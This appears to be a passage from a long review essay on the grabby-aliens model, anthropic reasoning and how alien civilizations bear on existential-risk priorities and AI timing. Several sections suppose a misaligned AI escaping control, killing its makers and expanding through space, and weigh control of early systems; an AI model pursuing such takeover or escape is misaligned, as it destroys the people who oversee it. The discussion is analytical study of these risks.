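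Kipping's calculation leaves out the power law, but including it would probably not strengthen the case for a deadline. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that hard steps make it much less likely that we would orbit a yellow star, unless planets with one side always facing their star are uninhabitable. Even if the smallest stars are ruled out, humans might still look early. If planets remain habitable for as long as their stars last, Kipping can exclude only stars below 0.59 times the Sun's mass with 95 percent confidence. Under the formula he uses, a star of that mass lasts about 48 billion years, which is long enough for humans to look early if there were six hard steps.

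### Whether evolution had hard steps

Biologists and Earth scientists have challenged the idea of hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been none. On their account, humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period because the planet's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. Each change in the environment made the next stage of evolution possible, and that stage then followed without extraordinary luck.

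The usual evidence for a hard step is that something evolved only once, but a transition can also look unique because every other lineage that made it died out. Researchers also disagree about which steps were hard. Mills and colleagues compare eight published proposals, which contain between two and ten steps, and only the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens* appear in all eight. Mills and colleagues claim to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

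Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but finds that two or three hard steps are enough. Bacteria evolved oxygen-releasing photosynthesis roughly half a billion years before much oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and complex cells then existed for more than a billion years before large animals appeared. These delays account for time that the basic model explains with additional hard steps.

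Hanson and colleagues calculate that humans are still within roughly the first 12 percent if there are two hard steps and planets last up to 20 billion years, so the puzzle is weaker but remains. With no hard steps, humans would look early only because long-lived stars provide most of the habitable time in the universe. But civilizations might then be much more common, which would make the empty sky harder to explain.

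A letter in the online review *Inference* argues, as a different objection, that human evolution depended on so many accidents that "advanced life", as Hanson uses the term, describes one species rather than a general class with members elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt estimates based on the particular steps in human ancestry. It is a weaker reason to doubt the idea of a deadline, because the model defines grabby civilizations by what they do, and very different creatures, or their machines, could still expand and fill space.

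### How much of the argument survives without hard steps

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) drops the hard steps and asks how many sources of expansion, whether civilizations or self-copying machines, it would take to fill the universe. If sources could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one source per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by today. At close to light speed, one per billion galaxies would have been enough.

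The fraction of the universe already filled is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where λ is the rate at which new sources appear in each galaxy and k depends on their speed and on how long they have had to spread. (This k is different from the timescale in Hanson's model.) The universe is half full when kλ is about 0.7 and 99.9 percent full when it is about 7, so a tenfold increase in the rate makes the difference. At a hundredth of the half-filling rate, less than 1 percent of the universe is full.

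This makes a half-filled universe look like a coincidence. Estimates of how often civilizations appear are uncertain by far more than a factor of a thousand, and Olson and Ord consider a range of 110 powers of ten. In most of that range, the universe today is either almost empty or almost full. Hanson's 40 to 50 percent comes from assuming that humanity's date is typical of grabby civilizations, which requires such civilizations to exist.

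SIA gives another reason to expect a partly filled universe. If civilizations like ours appear in proportion to λ, and only in unfilled space, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is largest when kλ = 1, when the universe is about 63 percent full. Kipping thus reaches a figure fairly close to Hanson's without hard steps, but the argument depends on accepting SIA. Under SSA, we learn little from finding ourselves in an empty region, because even a nearly full universe would have some empty regions, and any observers like us would have to live in them.

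SIA also changes what we should expect of our own future, as Olson and Ord show. It divides the initial probability of each expansion speed by the cube of that speed, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who started with equal odds on 10 and 90 percent of light speed would then favor the lower speed by 729 to 1. This weighs strongly against Hanson's estimate of more than half the speed of light. A complete search of the sky that found nothing would cancel this effect, because the region then known to be empty would be the same size whatever the speed.

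SIA similarly divides the initial probability of each value of q by q, where q is the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand. If 50 percent and 1 percent started out equally likely, 1 percent would become 50 times as likely as 50 percent. Seeing no alien civilizations doesn't reverse this update, but humanity surviving long enough to begin expanding would weaken it.

### What could confirm or refute the model

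Observations of planets around red dwarfs may provide the most useful evidence in the near future. The James Webb Space Telescope has studied planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1, and its data on two of the inner ones are consistent with their having no atmosphere. Results for a third planet, farther out, remain inconclusive. If nearly all such planets are airless, humanity's early appearance will need less explanation and the case for a deadline will weaken. Signs of complex life on even a few of them would strengthen that case considerably.

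Telescopes can also test the idea of hard steps. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, before oxygen built up, but probably won't find any whose atmospheres life has made rich in oxygen. If these oxygen-rich atmospheres proved common on older Earth-like planets, oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably not a hard step, and the alternative from Mills and colleagues would look more plausible.

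One infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. But if humanity lives in one of the remaining empty regions, nearby galaxies are the wrong place to look, so *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) recommends searching far from us. The paper also notes that a mostly filled universe is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales.

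Alien territory might also differ only slightly from empty space. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for long circular arcs at the territories' edges. If they found any, the estimate of the aliens' speed would have to come down, because it depends on our seeing no alien territory.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev (2026) goes further and argues that advanced civilizations would expand in ways that are hard to see. They might send small robotic probes, weighing perhaps 10 kilograms each, which could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years at a hundredth of the speed of light. Such probes need not prevent new civilizations from arising, so quiet expansion would set no deadline for civilizations to appear and would not explain why humanity appeared when it did. Ivliev thinks that any old civilization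 within reach would probably have left probes in or near the solar system, so searching there could test this possibility.

We are very unlikely to confirm the model directly any time soon. Cook simulated a million possible universes, and in the one that best fits the evidence, grabby civilizations already hold 22 percent of the observable universe. Even there, the chance that light from any of them will first reach Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 20 million.

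## The view that aliens would use the universe anyway

In the case for patience, human extinction means losing everything humanity could have created across billions of galaxies. But if expanding civilizations are common, others would eventually settle much of that space, and the loss would be only the difference between the value humanity would have created and the value they would create. That loss depends on how much of the space they would settle and how well they would use it compared with humanity. For example, if aliens settled half of the space and used it half as well, they would create a quarter of the value humanity would have, and the other three-quarters would be lost.

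### How much space others would recover

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, starts with a very wide range for the probability that an Earth-like planet produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies. High probabilities are unlikely because no such civilization has reached our galaxy. But under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence that life is common, which favors higher probabilities. Together, these considerations favor a probability about as high as it can be without making it surprising that no such civilization has reached us.

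Finnveden then simulates civilizations spreading at 80 percent of light speed until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang. On average, a civilization from Earth arrives first in 5 percent of the space it could reach. If it never set out, others would eventually take 64 percent of this 5 percent, and the rest would stay empty. With other assumptions about planets and travel speeds, the 64 percent figure ranges from roughly 50 to 80 percent.

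The value of preventing extinction then depends on what aliens would do with the space:

| Alien use of space, compared with human use | Value of preventing extinction (100% = displaced aliens don't matter) |
|---|---|
| Equally good | 36% |
| Half as good | 68% |
| Worthless | 100% |
| As harmful as human use is good | 164% |

Even someone who expects humans to do more harm than good in space could favor human expansion. On these numbers, aliens would otherwise take 64 percent of the space humans took, so human expansion would reduce the total harm if aliens were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as humans.

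### Whether human survival would still matter

In 2022, Maxwell Tabarrok took the argument much further, concluding that if intelligent life turns out to be common, people who care about the far future and about aliens should accept "higher volatility paths into the future" (quoted in Riché 2025, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*). These might include faster development of AI and biotechnology, which could bring either disaster or enormous progress.

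Tabarrok reaches this conclusion by responding to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the last 1 percent of deaths would be a greater loss than the other 99 percent, because they would end human history. Tabarrok replies that if aliens would create the same future value anyway, the last 1 percent of deaths matter about as much as any other 1 percent.

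This reversal requires almost perfect replacement. Suppose humanity's future would contain 10³⁵ lives and aliens would replace 99 percent of its value. Extinction would still lose the equivalent of 10³³ lives, vastly more than the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Someone who adds up lives this way would therefore still consider extinction far worse than an ordinary disaster. But the prospect of aliens replacing us can still change which work on the far future is most valuable, because a project that loses three-quarters of its value may become less valuable than its alternatives.

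MacAskill raised the same issue in 2023 in comments on Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), which represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve of value over time. He objected that this leaves out whatever would replace humanity. He thought one could reasonably give a 90 percent chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after human extinction, and a 90 percent chance that aliens would settle the same solar systems anyway. If these chances are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that nobody takes humanity's place. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect "how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all".

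The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has since questioned whether another technological species would evolve on Earth. In a written debate on the EA Forum, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Mogensen found it plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that accumulates technology. If so, a pandemic that killed only humans could permanently end technological civilization on Earth.

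Ord replied to MacAskill that humanity is more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. He also pointed out that civilizations could interact in many ways, with no clear best model. Even on Ord's view, the recovered share need not be negligible. Someone who gives aliens a 40 percent chance of existing within reach, and expects them to recover 90 percent of the space if they do, should expect them to recover 36 percent of it overall.

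The two philosophers also estimated how much space a delay would lose to aliens. MacAskill assumed that humanity would meet grabby civilizations in about a billion years, and calculated that each year of delay would lose about a millionth of the accessible resources. Ord's rough formula for the annual loss is

3f ÷ D,

where f is the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed and D is the average distance between the civilizations' starting points in light years. If D is a billion light years and f is close to 1, the loss is about 1 part in 300 million per year. That is about 17 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but far below MacAskill's figure, which would require civilizations to start only about 3 million light years apart. Ord's figure seems more reliable, since it follows from simple geometry and MacAskill doesn't show his steps.

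### Riché's two hypotheses

Maxime Riché's 2025 series on the EA Forum separates the argument into two hypotheses. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that humanity's civilization would create about as much value from each unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations would. If both are true, whether a civilization from Earth reaches space matters much less than how good that civilization is.

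To test the saturation hypothesis, Riché estimates the share of humanity's potential resources that others would recover. He takes Finnveden's calculation as a conservative estimate and Tristan Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk as his best guess:

| How a person weighs possible worlds | Using Finnveden's estimate | Using Cook's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what she causes herself | Probably below 1% | Probably below 50% |
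| Also counts the choices of her exact copies | 64% | 84% |

These percentages are expected shares of resources, not probabilities that the hypothesis is true, although Riché sometimes calls it "84 percent correct". He got the 84 percent by measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs, so the figure is approximate.

A simplified example shows why copies matter so much. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be sparse or crowded. In the sparse universe, humanity could take all the space within its reach, which nobody else would ever use. In the crowded universe, humanity could take only 5 percent, all of which aliens would otherwise use, but there are a thousand times as many exact copies of us as in the sparse one.

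Someone who counts only what she causes has 20 times as much space at stake in the sparse universe as in the crowded one. If she weights the two universes by the space at stake, she expects aliens to recover about 5 percent of what humanity would have taken. An evidential reasoner, who also counts her copies' choices, gives the crowded universe 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 times as much weight as the sparse one, so she expects aliens to recover about 98 percent. Their estimates can differ this much even if they agree on how likely each universe is.

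Because of the same effect, greater uncertainty about how common life is tends to raise the recovered share. A wider range of estimates gives at least some probability to crowded universes, and the many copies in them then multiply their weight.

The recovered resources might be less useful by the time aliens arrive. Riché suggests the aliens could take 40 billion years or more to reach some places, and many stars would burn out in the meantime. He guesses that the delay would waste about 6 percent of the recovered resources, reducing the 84 percent to 79 percent. But another species might evolve on Earth during its remaining one to two billion habitable years and settle the same space much sooner.

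For the similarity hypothesis, Riché's speculative guess is that other civilizations would create 95 to 99 percent as much value per unit of resources as humanity's. He uses 90 percent to be cautious. Combining this with the recovered share gives

0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75.

So if humanity never reached space, others would create about three-quarters of the value that a civilization from Earth would have created on average.

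That average includes futures in which a misaligned AI takes over and fills space with worthless things. The fallback value used so far, b, is a fraction of the value of success, so it equals 0.75 only if any civilization from Earth that reached space were certain to succeed. If such a civilization had a two-thirds chance of success, b would be 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. Aliens have to solve the alignment problem too, and Riché assumes they are about as likely to fail as humans are.

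### How aliens change the priorities

Riché's model has three possible outcomes. An aligned civilization from Earth reaches space and creates a value of 1, a misaligned AI from Earth reaches space and creates nothing of value, or nobody from Earth reaches space and aliens take over some of it. The expected value is

U = S · P(A|S) + (1 − S) · C.

Here S is the probability that Earth produces a spacefaring civilization of any kind, including one made up only of AI. P(A|S) is the probability that this civilization is aligned, and C is the expected value of what aliens would do with the space if Earth's civilization didn't use it. Riché sets C at 0.75 times the initial value of P(A|S) and holds it constant, because people on Earth can't affect how well aliens behave.

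In his optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds with a probability of 50 percent, and an aligned civilization always reaches space. If alignment fails, there is a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI spreads through space and a 50 percent chance that nobody from Earth does. This gives:

- S = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- P(A|S) = 0.5 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67
- C = 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5
- U = 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63

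If alignment stays equally likely, raising S by a small amount increases the expected value by that amount times (P(A|S) − C). This multiplier is 0.67 without aliens and 0.17 with them, so preventing extinction is about three-quarters less beneficial with aliens.

Riché compares four kinds of work, assuming equal effort on each. He also assumes that a probability is easiest to change near 50 percent and hardest near 0 or 100 percent, so he multiplies each result by p(1 − p), where p is the probability being changed. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment has a 1 percent chance of success.

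| Type of work | Optimistic, no aliens | Optimistic, with aliens | Pessimistic, no aliens | Pessimistic, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from nuclear war and pandemics (raising S) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Keeping misaligned AI from spreading through space | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Making a spacefaring civilization more likely to be aligned (raising P(A\|S)) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
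| Splitting effort between raising S and raising P(A\|S) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Making a spacefaring civilization more likely to be aligned ranks first in every column. Aliens don't change the value of this work, because they wouldn't get the civilization's space whether it was aligned or misaligned. The value of keeping misaligned AI from spreading changes most, rising from zero to four times the value of preventing nuclear war and pandemics. The numbers don't measure how easy the work is in practice, since Riché's assumption about effort is only a starting point.

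The model also strengthens MacAskill and Trammell's case for working on the quality of the future. In their main example, an extra point of quality was worth eight times as much as an extra point of survival. If survival meant only avoiding catastrophes that leave space empty, and aliens recovered three-quarters of the value, the ratio would rise to 32. MacAskill said in the 2025 symposium that he had long favored this work over preventing total extinction partly because aliens might exist. He thought that possibility would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

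### Why an expanding AI is worse than empty space

If aliens exist, human extinction and an AI takeover differ greatly, even though both are called "existential catastrophes". A pandemic that killed everyone would leave other galaxies for aliens to settle, whereas a misaligned AI that spread through space would take those galaxies and might defend them. In Riché's optimistic scenario, the space humanity could settle would be worth 0.5 if nobody from Earth ever used it. An aligned civilization would raise this to 1, while an expanding misaligned AI that valued nothing worthwhile would reduce it to 0. An AI that filled space with suffering would be worse still.

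Tabarrok's case for accepting more volatility depends on aliens having room to replace us if we lose the gamble. It therefore fails for AI if the likely disaster is an AI that expands into the space they would have used.

The distinction also affects how long to wait, since on an impersonal view the existence of aliens can be a reason to wait longer. In the earlier example, a delay that reduced the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent was worthwhile only if the chance of another disaster ending civilization in the meantime was below about 2.2 percent. Suppose instead that failure means an expanding AI that creates nothing of value, and that aliens would otherwise create three-quarters of the value that humanity could expect to create after the delay. A nuclear war or pandemic that ended civilization during the delay would then lose only a quarter as much value, and the limit would rise to about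 8.7 percent.

The opposite follows if a misaligned AI would leave space empty after taking control. If aliens then used that space, making failure worth 0.75 times as much as success, the largest loss from delay worth accepting would fall from 2.2 percent to about 0.5 percent of the value of success.

Riché gives several reasons why such an AI might not spread. Destroying humanity takes less ability than destroying it and then surviving without human workers, especially if AI learns to do intellectual work before physical work. Developers may train AI systems not to care about their own survival or long-term influence, and some effects of that training might last even if alignment fails. AI systems might also destroy one another in very fast conflicts.

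But participants in Tremlett's symposium thought it fairly unlikely that intelligent life from Earth would disappear entirely. One put the chance this century at well below 1 percent, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill saw perhaps a 1 to 5 percent chance that a catastrophe this century would kill humans and most other mammals, and that no technological species would evolve again. Riché likewise counts a misaligned AI that survives its takeover as "no extinction". If these views are right, the prospect of aliens using the universe is reassuring mainly for pandemics and other disasters that don't involve AI.

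Riché proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space. Developers could remove the preference if they later succeeded in making AI that accepted correction. But it would matter only in systems that had escaped control, and their training is the most likely to have failed. The proposal might still work if a simple aversion to expansion is easier to instill than a full set of human values, but Riché offers no experiments to show this.

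He also considers whether efforts to control early, fairly weak AI systems that might be misaligned could do harm. If one of these systems escaped, it might destroy humanity but be unable to survive or reach space. Preventing this could be harmful from an impersonal point of view if it only gave people time to build a stronger misaligned AI that did expand into space. Riché thinks such work is unlikely to be harmful overall. The scenario assumes that the extra time wouldn't help people solve alignment, although gaining that time is one of the main purposes of controlling early systems. People alive now would also have an overwhelming reason to prevent their own deaths, whatever happened to distant galaxies later.

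Aliens might also lose control of their own AI. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* treats a universe run by aliens and one run by humanity's misaligned AI as separate outcomes, and it specifies aliens who have solved their own alignment problem. But some of the civilizations that reached humanity's space might be machines that had killed their makers. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, a spacefaring civilization has only about a 2 percent chance of being aligned, so C is only 0.015 and aliens would save very little. People who think alignment is nearly impossible can therefore rely on aliens only if they expect aliens to be much better at alignment than humans.

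### Whether the decision theory supports the numbers

Riché's table suggests that the saturation hypothesis is mostly false for a causal decision theorist, but this is true only if the theorist also rejects SIA. A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA already considers crowded universes much more probable, without counting the choices of distant copies. Finnveden notes that SIA and the approach based on copies recommend the same actions to someone who wants to maximize total welfare. The high estimates therefore depend on accepting at least one of these two disputed principles.

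A comment on Finnveden's post describes a case where the two approaches differ. Suppose that under one theory, life arises on every planet almost exactly like Earth and on no others, while under another, every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA favors the first theory by two to one, because people exactly like us would be twice as common if it were true. A decision-maker who also counts similar reasoners on other kinds of planets gives far more weight to the second. The result depends on how similar two agents must be for one's choice to be evidence about the other's.

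Riché argues that people who are unsure between causal and evidential decision theory should mostly follow the evidential one. If a choice settles what a vast number of copies of the chooser do, far more seems to be at stake under evidential decision theory, so even a small probability that it is correct could be enough to decide the choice. He admits that this reasoning is not fully rigorous. It requires a way to compare stakes between two theories that disagree about what counts as a consequence of a choice, and it would favor whichever theory implies the largest stakes, almost regardless of the evidence for that theory.

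Riché suggests that humanity's choices may also be evidence about the choices of civilizations that merely resemble ours, which would give crowded universes even more weight. But some of those civilizations could be our neighbors. If they all neglected extinction risk because they expected others to use the universe, few might survive to use it. His model avoids this problem by assuming that humanity's choices are not correlated with those of other civilizations in the same reachable region. That assumption is reasonable for exact copies, which are extremely far away, but much less reasonable for the broader correlations he uses to suggest that 84 percent may be too low.

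### Whether aliens would do as well as humans

The 90 percent estimate for similarity has much less support than the 84 percent estimate for recovered space. Riché gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure for similarity lies between 0.25 and 2. With 84 percent of resources recovered, the combined ratio could be from 0.21 to 1.68. At the low end, aliens would make little difference to the case for preventing extinction. At the high end, they would use the space so much better than a civilization from Earth that preventing extinction would do harm if the extinction would have left space empty.

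Other writers whom Riché quotes disagree about the direction of the difference. Brian Tomasik suggests that humans may be unusually compassionate, so a random replacement would probably be less compassionate. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect human descendants to be more likely than aliens to share the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, because those values depend partly on human culture and brain structure.

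Riché expects similar value mainly because nobody knows how a civilization's origins would affect what it does over billions of years. He also thinks evolution and the demands of space travel may allow only certain kinds of species to expand. For example, a species that fought itself constantly might never leave its planet.

At the symposium, the researcher and grantmaker Tyler John rejected the similarity hypothesis because he has some control over what humans will do and none over what aliens will do. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns the average value of each civilization, not how much anyone can change it. Riché is correct on this point, since some aliens are presumably trying to improve their own civilizations too. Control over humanity's future is a strong reason to improve that future, but it makes humanity's survival more valuable only if people expect to use their control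 better than aliens will use theirs.

MacAskill made a more serious objection. Suppose humanity's future has value V, and a determined effort could raise it to V+ or a bad one lower it to V−. If we assume aliens are like us, it is unclear which of these values to assign to their future. MacAskill suggested comparing humanity's prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization, and thought people should be able to judge whether humanity's are considerably better or worse. Riché replied that the choice would matter little if people's efforts changed the future's expected value by less than 1 percent. Most individual projects may have effects that small, but he accepts that the people who choose the values of the first superintelligence could have a large one.

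Being very uncertain about both human and alien futures also doesn't mean that their expected values are similar. John believes that only a few very specific uses of space would achieve most of the possible value, and that civilizations will usually miss them. Suppose a human civilization has a 1 percent chance of finding such a use, an alien one has a 0.1 percent chance, and either future has little value otherwise. Both will almost certainly fail, but the human future has ten times the expected value. Even if aliens used 84 percent of the space humans would have used, they would replace only about 8 percent of the value lost through human extinction.

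## The view that other civilizations are a reason to build AI sooner

Expanding alien civilizations can also seem like a reason to build AI sooner. They might take space before humanity reaches it, or arrive as enemies that only an advanced AI could resist. Some people also treat the absence of visible aliens as evidence that AI is less dangerous than safety researchers fear, which would make building it sooner less risky.

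### What a late start would lose to rivals

Suppose humanity expands in every direction at a steady speed until it meets other civilizations T years from now. The radius of its territory depends on how long it has had to expand, so starting t years late shortens the radius by a share of t ÷ T. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of territory lost is about

3t ÷ T.

In Hanson's model, contact is roughly 200 million to 2 billion years away. With a ten-year delay, humanity would lose between 1 part in 7 million and 1 part in 70 million of its territory. This rough estimate ignores the expansion of space and probably overstates the loss. If two frontiers approach each other at the same speed, a ten-year delay moves their meeting point by only five years of travel, which halves the loss.

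Even the larger estimate is tiny compared with the risks from AI. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of failure by more than about 1 in 7 million, assuming that failure would leave nothing of value and the delay had no other drawbacks. In the earlier example, where waiting cut the risk from 10 to 8 percent, the largest acceptable loss from delay was 2.2 percent. A ten-year pause would let rivals take that much only if they would reach us within about 1,400 years.

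Any territory that humanity lost to other civilizations by delaying might not be wasted, since they would use it for something. Expanding faster can also make up for starting later. Even if contact were only 200 million years away, the extra research done during a ten-year delay would make up for the lost time if it made humanity's spacecraft faster by 1 part in 20 million.

### AI as a defense against aliens

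The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humanity may need advanced AI to protect itself from aliens. He assumes AI develops elsewhere in the universe much as it does on Earth. He expects AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, take control of its planet and perhaps spread through the galaxy. Any advanced civilization we meet would therefore probably be an AI, possibly with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Even if we aligned our own AI, we would have no obvious way to align an alien one.

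One of his reasons to expect hostility is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. According to this hypothesis, no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one might overtake a strong one through a burst of technological progress. Each is therefore safest if it hides and destroys any other civilization it finds.

Naudé illustrates this with a game in which Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal. An unknown civilization at the nearest star can reply, stay silent or attack. An attack destroys Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a possible future threat, while every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens' best response to a signal is to attack, so Earth's best choice is not to broadcast.

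This result comes largely from the game's payoffs. Peaceful contact is worth nothing in the game and attacking carries no penalty, although Naudé notes that an attack could reveal the attacker's location to others. If trade were valuable enough, or retaliation likely enough, attacking might no longer be the best response. Even if the game is realistic, it mainly supports keeping quiet, which doesn't require superintelligence.

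His other reason is what he calls the "Galactic Colonization Imperative". Any planet's resources eventually run out, and natural selection may favor civilizations that spread. A peaceful civilization might also expand in self-defense, because an aggressive one could arise elsewhere. An alien AI could therefore have a reason to take Earth before humans leave it.

Naudé draws three policy conclusions:

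- Humanity should consider speeding up AI development as a precaution.
- It should keep its economy growing until it can build AI with general human-level abilities and expand into the galaxy.
- It should put more effort into finding out why we see no aliens.

He adds that it may be wise to maintain radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with expanding into the galaxy.

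His own premises give little reason to hurry. He cites Hanson's estimate that contact is about 500 million years away. Suppose that aliens will attack once during that period, with every year equally likely, and that superintelligence would always save humanity. A ten-year delay would then add about 1 in 50 million to the chance that they attack while humanity is undefended. Hurrying would therefore be a mistake if it raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

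Ten years of extra progress would also make little difference against a rival that was millions of years ahead. Naudé could reply that technology has limits, and a superintelligence might reach them quickly enough to make the rival's head start unimportant. But then humanity would only need to reach those limits before the aliens arrived, so a ten-year delay would matter only if they arrived during those ten years. In a footnote, Naudé argues that an alien AI may eventually destroy humanity if humans never build their own, and that building one would give humanity at least a small chance of survival. This is a reason to build superintelligence at some point in the next few hundred million years, which is compatible with a very long pause.

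Naudé presents the paper as a thought experiment and gives some reasons to doubt its argument. AI systems have not evolved under the same pressures as humans, so they might prefer to cooperate with one another or keep apart. Very advanced civilizations might also learn everything they wanted through remote sensing, without visiting or conquering anyone.

### The Great Filter

Naudé considers it almost certain that humanity is not alone, because the universe contains so many planets. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between this expectation and the lack of any sign of aliens. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter becomes a visibly expanding civilization. The expected number of such civilizations is

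N × p × q,

where N is the number of planets on which life could start, p is the probability that one of them produces a civilization like ours, and q is the probability that such a civilization goes on to expand. Naudé cites estimates that put N at nearly 10²¹, so either p or q must be extremely small to explain an empty sky. If p is small enough, humanity has already passed the filter. Otherwise, the filter is ahead of us, and nearly every civilization at our stage either dies out or never expands. Bostrom therefore hoped that searches for life on Mars would find nothing, since a second origin of life so close to Earth would suggest that p is larger and q smaller.

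The astrophysicist Michael Garrett suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI makes q small. He argues that AI develops faster than the ability to live on several planets, so each civilization faces the danger while all its members are on one planet. Rival groups might use AI in weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

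Garrett estimates that civilizations remain detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by the chances of planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the number of years a civilization stays detectable. With optimistic values for the biological factors, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy is about

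0.01 × L,

or one or two at any given time. This is consistent with radio searches finding none. Garrett concludes that humanity urgently needs strict international regulation of AI and settlements on other planets, where people could also test advanced AI in isolation. So from the same empty sky that Naudé considers a possible sign of hostile AI, Garrett reaches nearly the opposite policy.

But much longer lifetimes fit the evidence equally well. Garrett notes that biologists often put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than he does. If the product of those chances were a million times smaller than he assumes, there would be only one detectable civilization in the galaxy at a time, even if each lasted 100 million years. A civilization could also stop sending detectable signals without dying. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) attributes the short period of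 detectability to rapid technological change.

A more basic problem with treating AI as the filter is that a superintelligence that kills its makers still exists afterwards. Garrett himself says that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. AI can therefore explain why we see no other civilizations only if it almost always destroys itself too, or almost never expands. An accidental nuclear war might meet this condition, but a takeover by an ambitious superintelligence doesn't.

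Ivliev similarly finds it hard to see why no civilization whose AI can run its own industry would send out even quiet probes. He discusses a 2026 article by Popov, who argues that expansion appeals to humans partly because of prestige, a motive rational machines would not share. Ivliev accepts this account of human motives but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI might expand to preserve knowledge, study rare life or protect itself from disaster. If Popov is right, though, the empty sky is no evidence about how often AI kills its makers, because AI would not expand whether or not it killed them.

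### Whether the empty sky makes rogue AI unlikely

The researcher Katja Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion about AI in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI from Earth is going to transform the reachable universe, humanity must be the first civilization to get this far in the region from which light could have reached us, because otherwise another civilization's AI would probably have transformed our surroundings already. The whole filter would then be behind us, and civilizations at our stage would be extremely rare. The self-indication assumption (SIA) counts strongly against this scenario, because it favors worlds with many civilizations like ours.

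Suppose two theories start out equally likely. Under the first, only our civilization has reached this stage, and an AI from Earth will certainly expand. Under the second, a thousand civilizations have reached it, and one in a thousand will produce an expanding AI. SIA makes the second theory a thousand times more likely than the first. The probability that an AI from Earth will expand then falls from about 50 percent to 0.2 percent.

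Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the likelihood of an AI explosion depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. If it does, an explosion is unlikely, because it would make nearly all observers AIs, and being human would be surprising. If it doesn't, the doomsday argument makes an explosion more likely, since that would be one way for the human population to end early.

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, finds that SIA and a related principle both imply a higher risk of extinction than people would otherwise expect, and that SSA does too under most assumptions. A commenter on her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, concludes that people should prioritize AI less relative to dangers that would stop a civilization from expanding.

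Aligned AI would also be likely to expand, however, so the argument counts against it just as strongly. Grace accepts that humanity is less likely to settle space peacefully as well as horribly. Suppose that the empty sky and SIA together make any kind of expansion a hundred times less likely, relative to no expansion:

| Outcome | Initial probability | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
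| Aligned AI expands | 60% | 2.9% |
| Misaligned AI kills its makers and expands | 20% | 1.0% |
| Nothing expands | 20% | 96.2% |

Misaligned expansion has become much less likely, but if anything expands, the chance that it is misaligned is still one in four. For someone who holds an impersonal view, most of the stakes are in the cases where something expands. The update reduces the expected value of hurrying and of waiting by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is better. This assumes that delay doesn't affect the filter. If the filter were a pandemic or a war that superintelligence could prevent, there would be more reason to hurry, but if it were a war caused by AI, there would be more reason to wait.

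The last row also offers little comfort to people alive now, because it includes every disaster that leaves space empty, such as an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down.

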